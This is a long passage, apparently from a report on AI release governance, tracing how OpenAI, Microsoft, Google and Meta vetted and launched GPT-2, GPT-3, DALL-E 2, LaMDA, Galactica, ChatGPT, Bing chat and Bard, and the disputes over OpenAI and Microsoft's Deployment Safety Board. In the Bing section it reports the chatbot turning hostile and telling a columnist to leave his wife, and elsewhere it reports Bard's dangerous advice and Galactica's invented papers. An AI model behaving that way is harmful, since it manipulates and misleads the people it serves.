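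| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, a model card and an updated report |

Between release stages, OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to the larger models. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In an early experiment with hand-picked samples, 72% of one group judged the stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later study without hand-picking, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 on a ten-point credibility scale, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91, according to OpenAI. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away.

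OpenAI treated the small difference in credibility between the outputs of its two largest models as a reason to release the largest. That difference was reassuring only because the 774-million-parameter model, which had brought the larger increase in credibility, was already public.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

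Staff also monitored forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that they found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill, and no sign that anyone was building tools to do so. Staff acknowledged that such monitoring would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals, who had the most means to misuse the model.

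OpenAI went ahead with the release anyway, and other labs' work seems to have strongly influenced its decision. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One group of students published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich had planned to publish his own but changed his mind after talking to researchers. By November larger language models were already public, so withholding the last GPT-2 model would have protected hardly anyone. OpenAI said it was finishing the sequence to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

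The partners only advised OpenAI, which chose them and made each decision itself. OpenAI said that a worrying finding from one of them might change its plans. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors picked by a developer might otherwise keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing their access.

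Many researchers thought OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was for publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it fear-mongering and a stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before it published the research, and that one resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse." KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a theory that stories about dangerous AI would also make OpenAI's safety work look more valuable.

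Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not confident people would use the model for more good than harm. OpenAI clearly wanted press coverage, since it briefed journalists, but it could also have been worried. A publicity stunt would have needed only the February announcement, not months of negotiating research agreements. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, made the better criticism that withholding the model would hurt students and poorly funded researchers while doing little to stop anyone determined to copy it. The replications suggest she was right about the copying.

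### GPT-3

OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July. In June 2020 it launched its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that lets a customer's software send text to a model running on OpenAI's computers and get a reply. The main model was GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI did not release.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing it. Sales would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run a model that large, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. Selling access served both safety and revenue, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was due to caution.

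OpenAI opened its API as a private beta, which was free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Tens of thousands of developers applied for access. Those OpenAI admitted could experiment, but they needed a second approval before their app went live. Packt's *Going live*, a chapter in a handbook for GPT-3 developers, explains that OpenAI counted an app as live once it served more than five people, even if they were all colleagues. If developers launched without approval, OpenAI could revoke their access immediately and without warning.

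OpenAI's application form asked for a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and plans for growth. Reviewers considered who would use the product, how the developer would deal with misuse, and above all how open-ended the product was. They were wary of anything that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Developers could improve their chances of approval by restricting the topic, limiting the length of replies or having a person check them. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts.

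This was a real veto, but it applied to other companies' products, and OpenAI lost little by refusing one small developer. OpenAI was less strict with its own model. Businesses were building on GPT-3 while academics were still testing it for bias, and Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told a Vox reporter in 2021 that "maybe that should change for future models". OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) acknowledges that staff first saw GPT-3 as an internal research artefact and filtered toxic material from its training data less aggressively than they might have for a product.

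By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and the models were producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Reading one day's output at 250 words a minute would take 37,500 people eight hours. OpenAI approved each application's purpose in advance, which took much less work, and limited how much text a customer could generate and how quickly.

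OpenAI had capped the length of replies because it feared long fake articles, a worry left over from GPT-2. In a pilot study, the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and staff began to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater risk. They stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, in cases that included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. This is good evidence for starting with a small group of users, since OpenAI had not predicted much of this misuse in its risk analysis. It is weaker evidence of how common disinformation was, because a careful influence campaign is harder to spot than spam.

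OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, crediting better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) took the change as a sign that the company thought it could monitor a wider public. Developers still needed approval before going live. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that from 25 October 2022 developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval, and that from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications.

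In the OpenAI forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, developers recalled long delays under the old system and welcomed the speed of the new one. One worried about spending months on a product only to find that he had misunderstood the rules. OpenAI now had to catch unacceptable applications instead of requiring developers to show that theirs were acceptable. OpenAI launched ChatGPT three weeks after it dropped registration.

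### DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. In February 2022, before opening it to the public, OpenAI asked 23 external researchers to red-team it. One of their main recommendations was to start with trusted users only, and OpenAI agreed. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) put the first group at about 400 people: employees, board members, and academics and artists the company had picked. They could not use the pictures commercially.

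With the preview, OpenAI published an early system card titled "Risks and Limitations". The card included the company's own examples of stereotyped pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. OpenAI had also tried removing sexual images from the training data, partly to protect women, and found that the model then produced fewer images of women overall. OpenAI conceded in the card that even a harmless preview might encourage others to invest in similar technology. Brundage told Vox that some OpenAI researchers were themselves eager to release the model because they saw others catching up.

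On 18 May OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E 2 from a waiting list. Users had already made more than 3 million images. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or at most about 15 in every 100,000 images downloaded or shared. OpenAI also asked users not to share realistic faces.

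OpenAI had been admitting 1,000 people a week to its preview of DALL-E 2, a rate at which admitting a million would have taken 19 years. In July 2022 it opened the service to more than a million people, began charging $15 for 460 images beyond a free allowance, and let users sell what they made. It dropped the waiting list in September, when 1.5 million users were making 2 million images a day. If those users had shared every image and broken the rules as often as the preview group did, reviewers would have confirmed up to 300 violations a day.

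Before OpenAI removed the waitlist for DALL·E in 2022, it improved its filters and, after early users flagged problems, changed how the model drew people. But OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) also says that pricing "enabled" the company to admit the first million users. OpenAI officials had worried that their servers would be overwhelmed if too many people used the model at once, according to an NPR report carried by LAist. Access was therefore limited partly by a shortage of computing power, which paying customers helped to relieve, and not only by caution.

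Competitors were also moving faster. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. OpenAI's restricted preview had lasted little more than three months, compared with nine months for GPT-2's staged release. The red team's advice had shaped the start of the preview, but no rule set a minimum length for it.

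### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google had the most elaborate written procedure of the three companies. It adopted its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. That December Kent Walker, who oversaw legal and policy matters, described how the company applied them. A "responsible innovation" team, which included ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and human rights specialists, assessed projects first. Senior experts from across the company advised on technical questions, and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases.

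Reviewers had to consider how large, severe and likely the best and worst outcomes would be. Google had completed more than 100 reviews by then and had decided not to sell a general-purpose facial recognition service, so a review could stop a product. But Google's executives made the final decision, and the company would profit from the products they approved.

In January 2020 Google researchers described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Human raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best rival chatbot. Google did not release a research demo, citing problems with safety and bias. It said it might publish the weights in the coming months, but it never released Meena to the public.

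Meena's successor was LaMDA, which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented at a conference in May 2021. Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on Meena, and Noam Shazeer, one of Google's best-known AI researchers, wanted a public demonstration and a version inside Google Assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives turned them down repeatedly, saying at least once that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Pichai asked both men to stay but would not promise a launch. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022. Shazeer later said that large companies saw too much brand risk to launch anything fun.

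In August 2022, Google began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA through an app that offered three narrow activities, including a chat limited to the subject of dogs.

The Principles gave Google's executives a reason not to launch LaMDA, but they set no score that would qualify it for launch. Google also made most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly, and sometimes wrongly, could damage both that income and the company's reputation for accuracy. Like Potter at Xerox, the executives may have had commercial reasons to keep a laboratory's invention off the market. The public evidence does not show whether the Principles or these commercial reasons counted for more. Anthropic had no existing business to protect, yet it also chose not to release a version of Claude that it had in 2022.

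### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Google also reviewed what its researchers published. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. They argued that training such models used a lot of energy, that nobody could properly check the vast amount of text they were trained on, and that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

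That November, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper a day before an outside deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Scientific reviewers commonly raise the second complaint, but colleagues replied that Google's reviewers normally looked for confidential information, not gaps in the citations, and that the company often didn't enforce the two-week rule. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Reuters then reported that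 Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year, which required researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff, and that managers had asked some authors not to portray its technology negatively.

In this case there was a written rule, but a manager could decide when to enforce it, and the author could not question the reviewers. Google was using internal review to restrain both language models and criticism of them. An outsider who trusted the company's refusal to launch LaMDA had to trust much the same management to say honestly what was wrong with the model.

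### Galactica

Meta's researchers published more freely. In May 2022 they gave outside academics the weights of a large language model, OPT-175B, on request and for non-commercial research only. On 15 November they put another model, Galactica, online for anyone to try. They had trained it on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents, and promoted it as a tool that could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles.

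Users soon got Galactica to produce confident-sounding nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on subjects he knew and found that the answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Galactica also generated fake papers and attributed them to real scientists. The website warned that language models make things up, but that warning was inadequate for a product presented as a way to organise science.

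Meta withdrew the Galactica demonstration after three days. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. The weights remained available to researchers, so Meta had removed only the easiest way to use the model.

Meta released Galactica as a free research demonstration, and in this case having no product made the lab less careful. It had no customers to lose, and researchers usually want to publish quickly. Meta withdrew the demonstration within days because of public criticism, though no written threshold or outside authority required it to. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI publicly released ChatGPT, which had the same tendency to invent facts and references.

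## ChatGPT, Bing and Bard, 2022 to 2023

In the week that Meta took Galactica offline, OpenAI's executives decided to release ChatGPT, and they opened it to the public on 30 November 2022. By the end of March 2023, Microsoft and Google had released their own chatbots despite written warnings from some of their employees.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI spent most of 2022 preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model, which it planned to release in early 2023 with a few chatbots for trying it out. In mid-November, an executive told staff to get a free chatbot ready in two weeks, using an older model. They took 13 days, according to a New York Times column that Khaleej Times reprinted. People who knew the company's workings told the columnist that some executives feared a rival would launch a chatbot first. The executives also thought feedback on the old model would help them improve the new one.

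The rival may have been Anthropic, which was holding back its chatbot Claude to do safety research. In a 2026 Reuters article carried by Daily Sabah, four unnamed people said that rumours of Anthropic's project led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to order a competing product immediately. If they are right, Anthropic's unreleased chatbot still hastened a release at OpenAI.

Two OpenAI researchers, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, put less weight on competition in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). They said that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product, and that John Schulman, a co-founder, cast the deciding vote for an early launch. He and Altman thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Both accounts could be true, since Altman may have given the order and Schulman may have settled the date. But Fedus and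 Kim still worked for OpenAI, which gave them a reason to play down competition.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, remembered the executive team spending a whole meeting on whether to release ChatGPT. According to OODA Loop's summary of his CNBC interview, he said some people doubted that releasing it was the right thing to do, or worth the company's time. At least part of the debate was therefore about the use of company time rather than safety.

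The team had shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives. Fedus recalled that roughly 10% of them used it every day, which would be about five people. The trial could show whether people liked the chatbot, but 50 friendly users were unlikely to find a rare fault or attempt serious abuse. Kim said that much of the system already existed when Schulman made the decision, but that nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities. Staff cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and concentrated on red-teaming in their remaining two weeks.

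OpenAI could also point to the model's history. It had finished training the GPT-3.5 series early in 2022, and ChatGPT was a model from that series with extra training for conversation. According to OpenAI (2022), human trainers wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from the chatbot. A second model learned from those rankings to score answers, and OpenAI used the scores to train the chatbot. It had used nearly the same method for InstructGPT, which its customers already had, and VentureBeat covered ChatGPT that week as part of the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI also reused its Moderation API, a filter that warns about or blocks some kinds of unsafe text.

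Reviewers could therefore treat ChatGPT as a known model in a new interface, but the interface changed who could use the model and for what. Until that autumn, developers had to apply for permission to offer the public an open-ended chatbot built on OpenAI's models, and reviewers were wary of such products. OpenAI made its own chatbot free to almost anyone who created an account.

OpenAI published no system card for ChatGPT, but it listed known faults in the launch post, including plausible but wrong answers and occasional compliance with harmful instructions. It said wrong answers were hard to fix because the training had no source of truth to check replies against, and because a more cautious model refused questions it could have answered correctly. OpenAI evidently did not think these faults justified delaying the release, and it did not say what would have justified a delay.

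According to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023), many employees outside the project, including some in safety jobs, did not realise that the launch had happened. However, the launch post credits some people who worked on safety, including Jan Leike, who led alignment research, and Sandhini Agarwal, the policy researcher who had wanted earlier bias testing for future models. The Atlantic's account therefore suggests only that the team could launch without consulting the rest of the safety staff.

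In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Agarwal said that people inside OpenAI viewed ChatGPT as a "research preview", an early look at something more polished and a way to collect feedback on its flaws. Fedus added that they had not wanted to oversell it. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* says that OpenAI told staff not to frame the release as a product launch. DALL-E 2 had also begun as a preview, but OpenAI had picked its first users and admitted others from a waiting list. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on the first day and used the word "preview" to lower expectations.

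In an internal poll, most OpenAI employees guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. Greg Brockman, the company's president, predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times article that New Savanna (2023) quotes. Users in Japan crashed the servers within hours of the release. After five days ChatGPT had more than a million users, and after two months it had over 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day.

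The better-known figure of 100 million users came from SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered the lower number much more reliable because it came from people with knowledge of OpenAI's own figures. Even at the lower number, a fault that appeared once in 100,000 visits would have turned up about 50 times a day. If 50,000 people had visited daily, as the more optimistic employees might have imagined, it would have turned up once every two days.

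The low-key launch is fairly easy to defend given what staff knew in November. Developers already had similar models, OpenAI had disclosed the main faults, and it could switch the service off. It had also learned from GPT-3 that users find kinds of misuse its own analysts miss. Complaints in the first months were mostly about wrong or biased answers and cheating at school, which fits the judgement that the old model posed no great danger.

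The forecast is the weakest part of this defence. DALL-E 2 had reached 1.5 million users two months earlier, so OpenAI had recent evidence that a new AI tool could spread quickly. A waiting list would have done almost no harm if only 50,000 people had wanted to join, and would have given staff time to deal with problems if millions did. It would also have slowed the feedback OpenAI wanted, and perhaps reduced its lead over competitors.

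Nobody told OpenAI's outside directors about the ChatGPT launch, so they had no chance to raise issues beforehand. Three former directors testified about this in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn from charity to business. Robertson and Lopatto's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that Helen Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), she described this as routine for major developments. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also covers testimony by another director, Tasha McCauley, and reports that Altman failed to inform the board of the decision to launch.

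Shivon Zilis went further, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence, but Toner had no such tie to him and gave a similar account of the lack of communication. Under cross-examination, Altman disagreed with former colleagues who said he had misled them, and he attributed his brief dismissal in 2023 to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The Mendocino Voice's (2026) long report of his testimony includes no explanation from him of why the other directors heard nothing about ChatGPT. Part of the board did know, because Altman and Brockman were directors as well as running the company.

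### Bing chat

Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. It included a chatbot that ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft let people in from a waiting list, and more than a million joined the list within two days.

In 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Mollman (2023) suggested in Fortune that this failure helped Microsoft get ahead of Google. Before releasing Bing chat, Microsoft had people red-team it and used an AI model to play hostile users in simulated conversations.

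Some of Microsoft's own experts had objected long before that. In about May 2022, ethicists and other employees warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking, according to the New York Times article excerpted in Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*

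The failures that made the news were instead the hostile or bizarre replies that Bing gave, within days of the launch, to people who kept talking to it. It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and accused him of being rude. After two hours of conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

A language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so one strange answer makes another more likely. On 15 February, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment. Its testers had prepared for people who wanted harmful information from a search engine, and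 probably spent less time on people who just wanted to chat.

On 17 February, ten days after the announcement, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It said that only about 1% of conversations had run to more than 50 messages. At that rate, a million conversations would still include 10,000 of that length. Users complained about the limits, and four days later Microsoft raised them to six questions per conversation and 60 per day.

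Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems like these would be impossible to discover in the lab. That seems too strong, since a tester could also have talked to Bing for two hours, and Microsoft had already tried the chatbot on users in India. He was right that the public found the problem quickly, and Microsoft could then change the service for everyone at once. Pixel Envy's *Google's Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence* said that Google's managers probably felt somewhat vindicated for having moved more slowly.

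In March 2023 Microsoft dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team, which helped engineers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. The newsletter Platformer, which broke the story, reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Platformer also obtained audio of a meeting that October in which John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Microsoft's top executives were pressing staff hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast.

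The final dismissals came a month after Bing's launch, so they cannot have caused its failures. The October reorganisation might have contributed, though the New York Times reported that the remaining members joined daily meetings with the Bing engineers. Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs across the company at the time. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said that hundreds of people still worked on AI ethics. Even at full size, the team had only given advice and could not have stopped Bing. But people who write rules in a central office are less likely to notice a bad design choice than a colleague who attends the engineers' meetings.

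### Bard

ChatGPT threatened Google more than it did Microsoft, because Google depended far more on search advertising. In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red" and moved staff onto AI products. The company then proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). One of six current and former Google and Meta employees interviewed for the same article said that Meta staff were also circulating memos urging faster approval of AI at their company.

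The best view of how Google's leaders spoke to its reviewers comes from a recording of Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group, briefing her staff. She described a meeting she had attended after ChatGPT's release between Kent Walker, by then Google's top lawyer, and the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council. In the New York Times article that Communications Today reproduced, she recalls Walker telling the council "This is the company priority" and then "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." This is her account, so his actual words may have been milder, but she was briefing the people who would review the products and had little reason to exaggerate.

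Google's AI Principles had not changed, but Bloomberg reported that Gennai also told staff in December that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on several measures of readiness. She said a product would still need 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness.

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA, the model it had long withheld. In Google's own advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The Guardian reported that investors sold Google's shares heavily when the mistake came out. A search company could now lose money by launching a bad chatbot as well as by not having one. Google asked its employees to help test Bard.

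Bloomberg published some of their reactions in April, in an article that Insurance Journal carried as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). It drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Screenshots showed one tester calling Bard "a pathological liar" and another calling it "cringe-worthy". One employee wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Employees almost certainly wrote these things, but we can't tell from a few vivid complaints how often Bard was wrong, or how many of these faults Google fixed before the launch.

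The most serious allegation comes from unnamed sources. In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk assessment that recommended against releasing Bard, which they thought made inaccurate and dangerous statements. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she had overruled her team.

Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks that the reviewers had missed. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, because she had then passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of those internal debates. Neither news organisation published the two versions of the assessment,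 so outsiders cannot check whether her changes made it more or less alarming.

Gennai also told the New York Times that, because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. Dangerous diving advice from a finished product would be a reason to hold it back, but because Google called Bard an experiment, the same finding became a risk to list, warn users about and keep working on after launch. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also expected the public to forgive the faults of anything called an experiment.

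Google did set some limits when it opened Bard on 21 March. It admitted people in the United States and Britain from a waiting list, kept the chatbot separate from its main search page, and warned that answers could be wrong. But Google published no rule for what level of harm would make it stop, and neither did OpenAI for its research preview or Microsoft for Bing. Researchers who run a medical trial usually set such a rule beforehand.

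### How the answers changed

Before ChatGPT, fear of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal trouble had slowed the large technology companies. In December 2023, after more than 80 interviews, The New York Times concluded that these fears mattered much less once ChatGPT was out. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called the competition "a race to the bottom". The competition affected some of the five questions that describe a release decision more than others.

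| Question | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | Outside developers no longer needed approval for each app, and OpenAI's own app used a model it already sold | A new model in Bing went through testing, and failures in public use led to new limits | AI products still went to reviewers, but Google proposed a shorter route |
| Who produces the evidence? | Staff and about 50 friends and relatives, after 23 outside red-teamers for DALL-E 2 | Staff and simulated users, with fewer ethicists working beside the engineers | Specialist reviewers and ordinary employees |
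| How long do they have? | 13 days from the order to the launch | No published minimum | About three months from the code red to Bard's opening, after years of withholding LaMDA |
| Who decides? | Altman and Schulman, by differing accounts | Senior executives | Senior leaders from product, research and business |
| Who can overrule a refusal? | Executives, with the outside directors unaware of the launch | Executives, since the ethics team only advised | Senior leaders, who received an assessment that Gennai had changed |

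Executives already made the final release decisions at all three companies before ChatGPT. Google's executives had kept LaMDA from the public, and in March 2023 they released Bard under the same AI Principles.

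## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review their most capable models before release. It is one of the best-documented internal reviews at an AI company because former OpenAI executives, directors and employees testified about it under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The panel was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which dismissed Altman in November 2023.

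### The panel and its powers

Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board in a document for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required them. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into something else. Staff prepared files for the reviewers on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including results from adversarial testing and sometimes from outside evaluators. Microsoft then reviewed each product separately, because a product can have protections that the model alone lacks.

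Microsoft did not name the board's members, give a voting rule or explain what would happen if the two companies disagreed. A refusal should have kept a model away from both companies' customers. But Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had the right to reuse OpenAI's models, and OpenAI developed them on Microsoft's computers. If Microsoft had gone ahead after OpenAI's members voted no, those members could have complained to their own executives but probably could not have cut off the model. It is therefore unclear whether the board ever had a veto or only gave advice that both companies usually took.

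Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that she described the Deployment Safety Board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, thought the company's safety procedures, including the Deployment Safety Board, rarely slowed anything down.

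It is unclear when the panel was formed. In 2023 Microsoft wrote that it had used the panel's process to review GPT-4, but a year later its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that "a predecessor" of the panel had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology. Both statements could be true if the panel had changed its name or form, but then outsiders do not know exactly which rules applied in 2022, when the first two of three disputes about the panel began.

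### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who relied on insiders.

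Miscommunication, which Altman blamed for his later dismissal, is a possible explanation. A busy chief executive with one approval granted and two pending might carelessly have reported all three as settled. Nobody has publicly established what Altman knew when he spoke to the directors.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI or Microsoft released the other two enhancements without approval. GPT-4 did not come out until March 2023, so the panel still had time to approve them before the release. If it did, nobody skipped a review, and the remaining complaint is that Altman gave the directors wrong information. That would still be serious, because the directors relied on him to report the panel's decisions. If the panel had sent its decisions directly to them, Toner would have seen the discrepancy at once.

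### Bing in India

Before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, it tested a version on the public in India, where people were complaining about it by November 2022. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* noted that the test version, known as Sidney, already had problems like those that later made the news.

In June 2024, two months after resigning, Kokotajlo told The New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed this test had used the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the panel's approval first. He said the panel found out about the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. The NZ Herald carried the article, along with Shaw's reply that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

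Microsoft had made a similar statement in February 2023, when it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may have been accurate about 2020, but it did not address what Microsoft was testing two years later. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the Indian test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. Platformer's doubts were reasonable at the time, because Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him.

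Microsoft's denial was wrong. The company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which covers a New Yorker investigation. Drawing on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, the New Yorker's reporters found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the panel's clearance.

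OpenAI's directors learned of the incident by chance. An employee pulled one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside as she left a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India, according to passages from The New Yorker that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

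Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, described the Indian test to the jury in May 2026. The team prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Campbell did not think the model in India posed a huge risk. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she was instead concerned about OpenAI's need "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

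Campbell's argument holds even if nobody was harmed, because a company that can skip a review whenever it thinks the risk is low has already answered the question the reviewers were supposed to consider. DSC Communications made the same mistake in 1991, when it skipped its usual testing because a software change was small. A review might have changed nothing in India. But the reviewers could have learned about Bing's behaviour from users' complaints in November, three months before its main launch, if somebody had collected the complaints and the panel had been willing to act on them.

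Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded. This weakens Musk's standing as a critic more than it weakens her account, because a company can be more careful than a rival and still miss one of its own reviews.

Nobody has publicly said who at Microsoft authorised the Indian test, or whether that person knew that the panel had to approve it. It is also unclear when Altman found out. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the deployment at the time. If so, Altman could not have told the directors about it then.

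### GPT-4 Turbo

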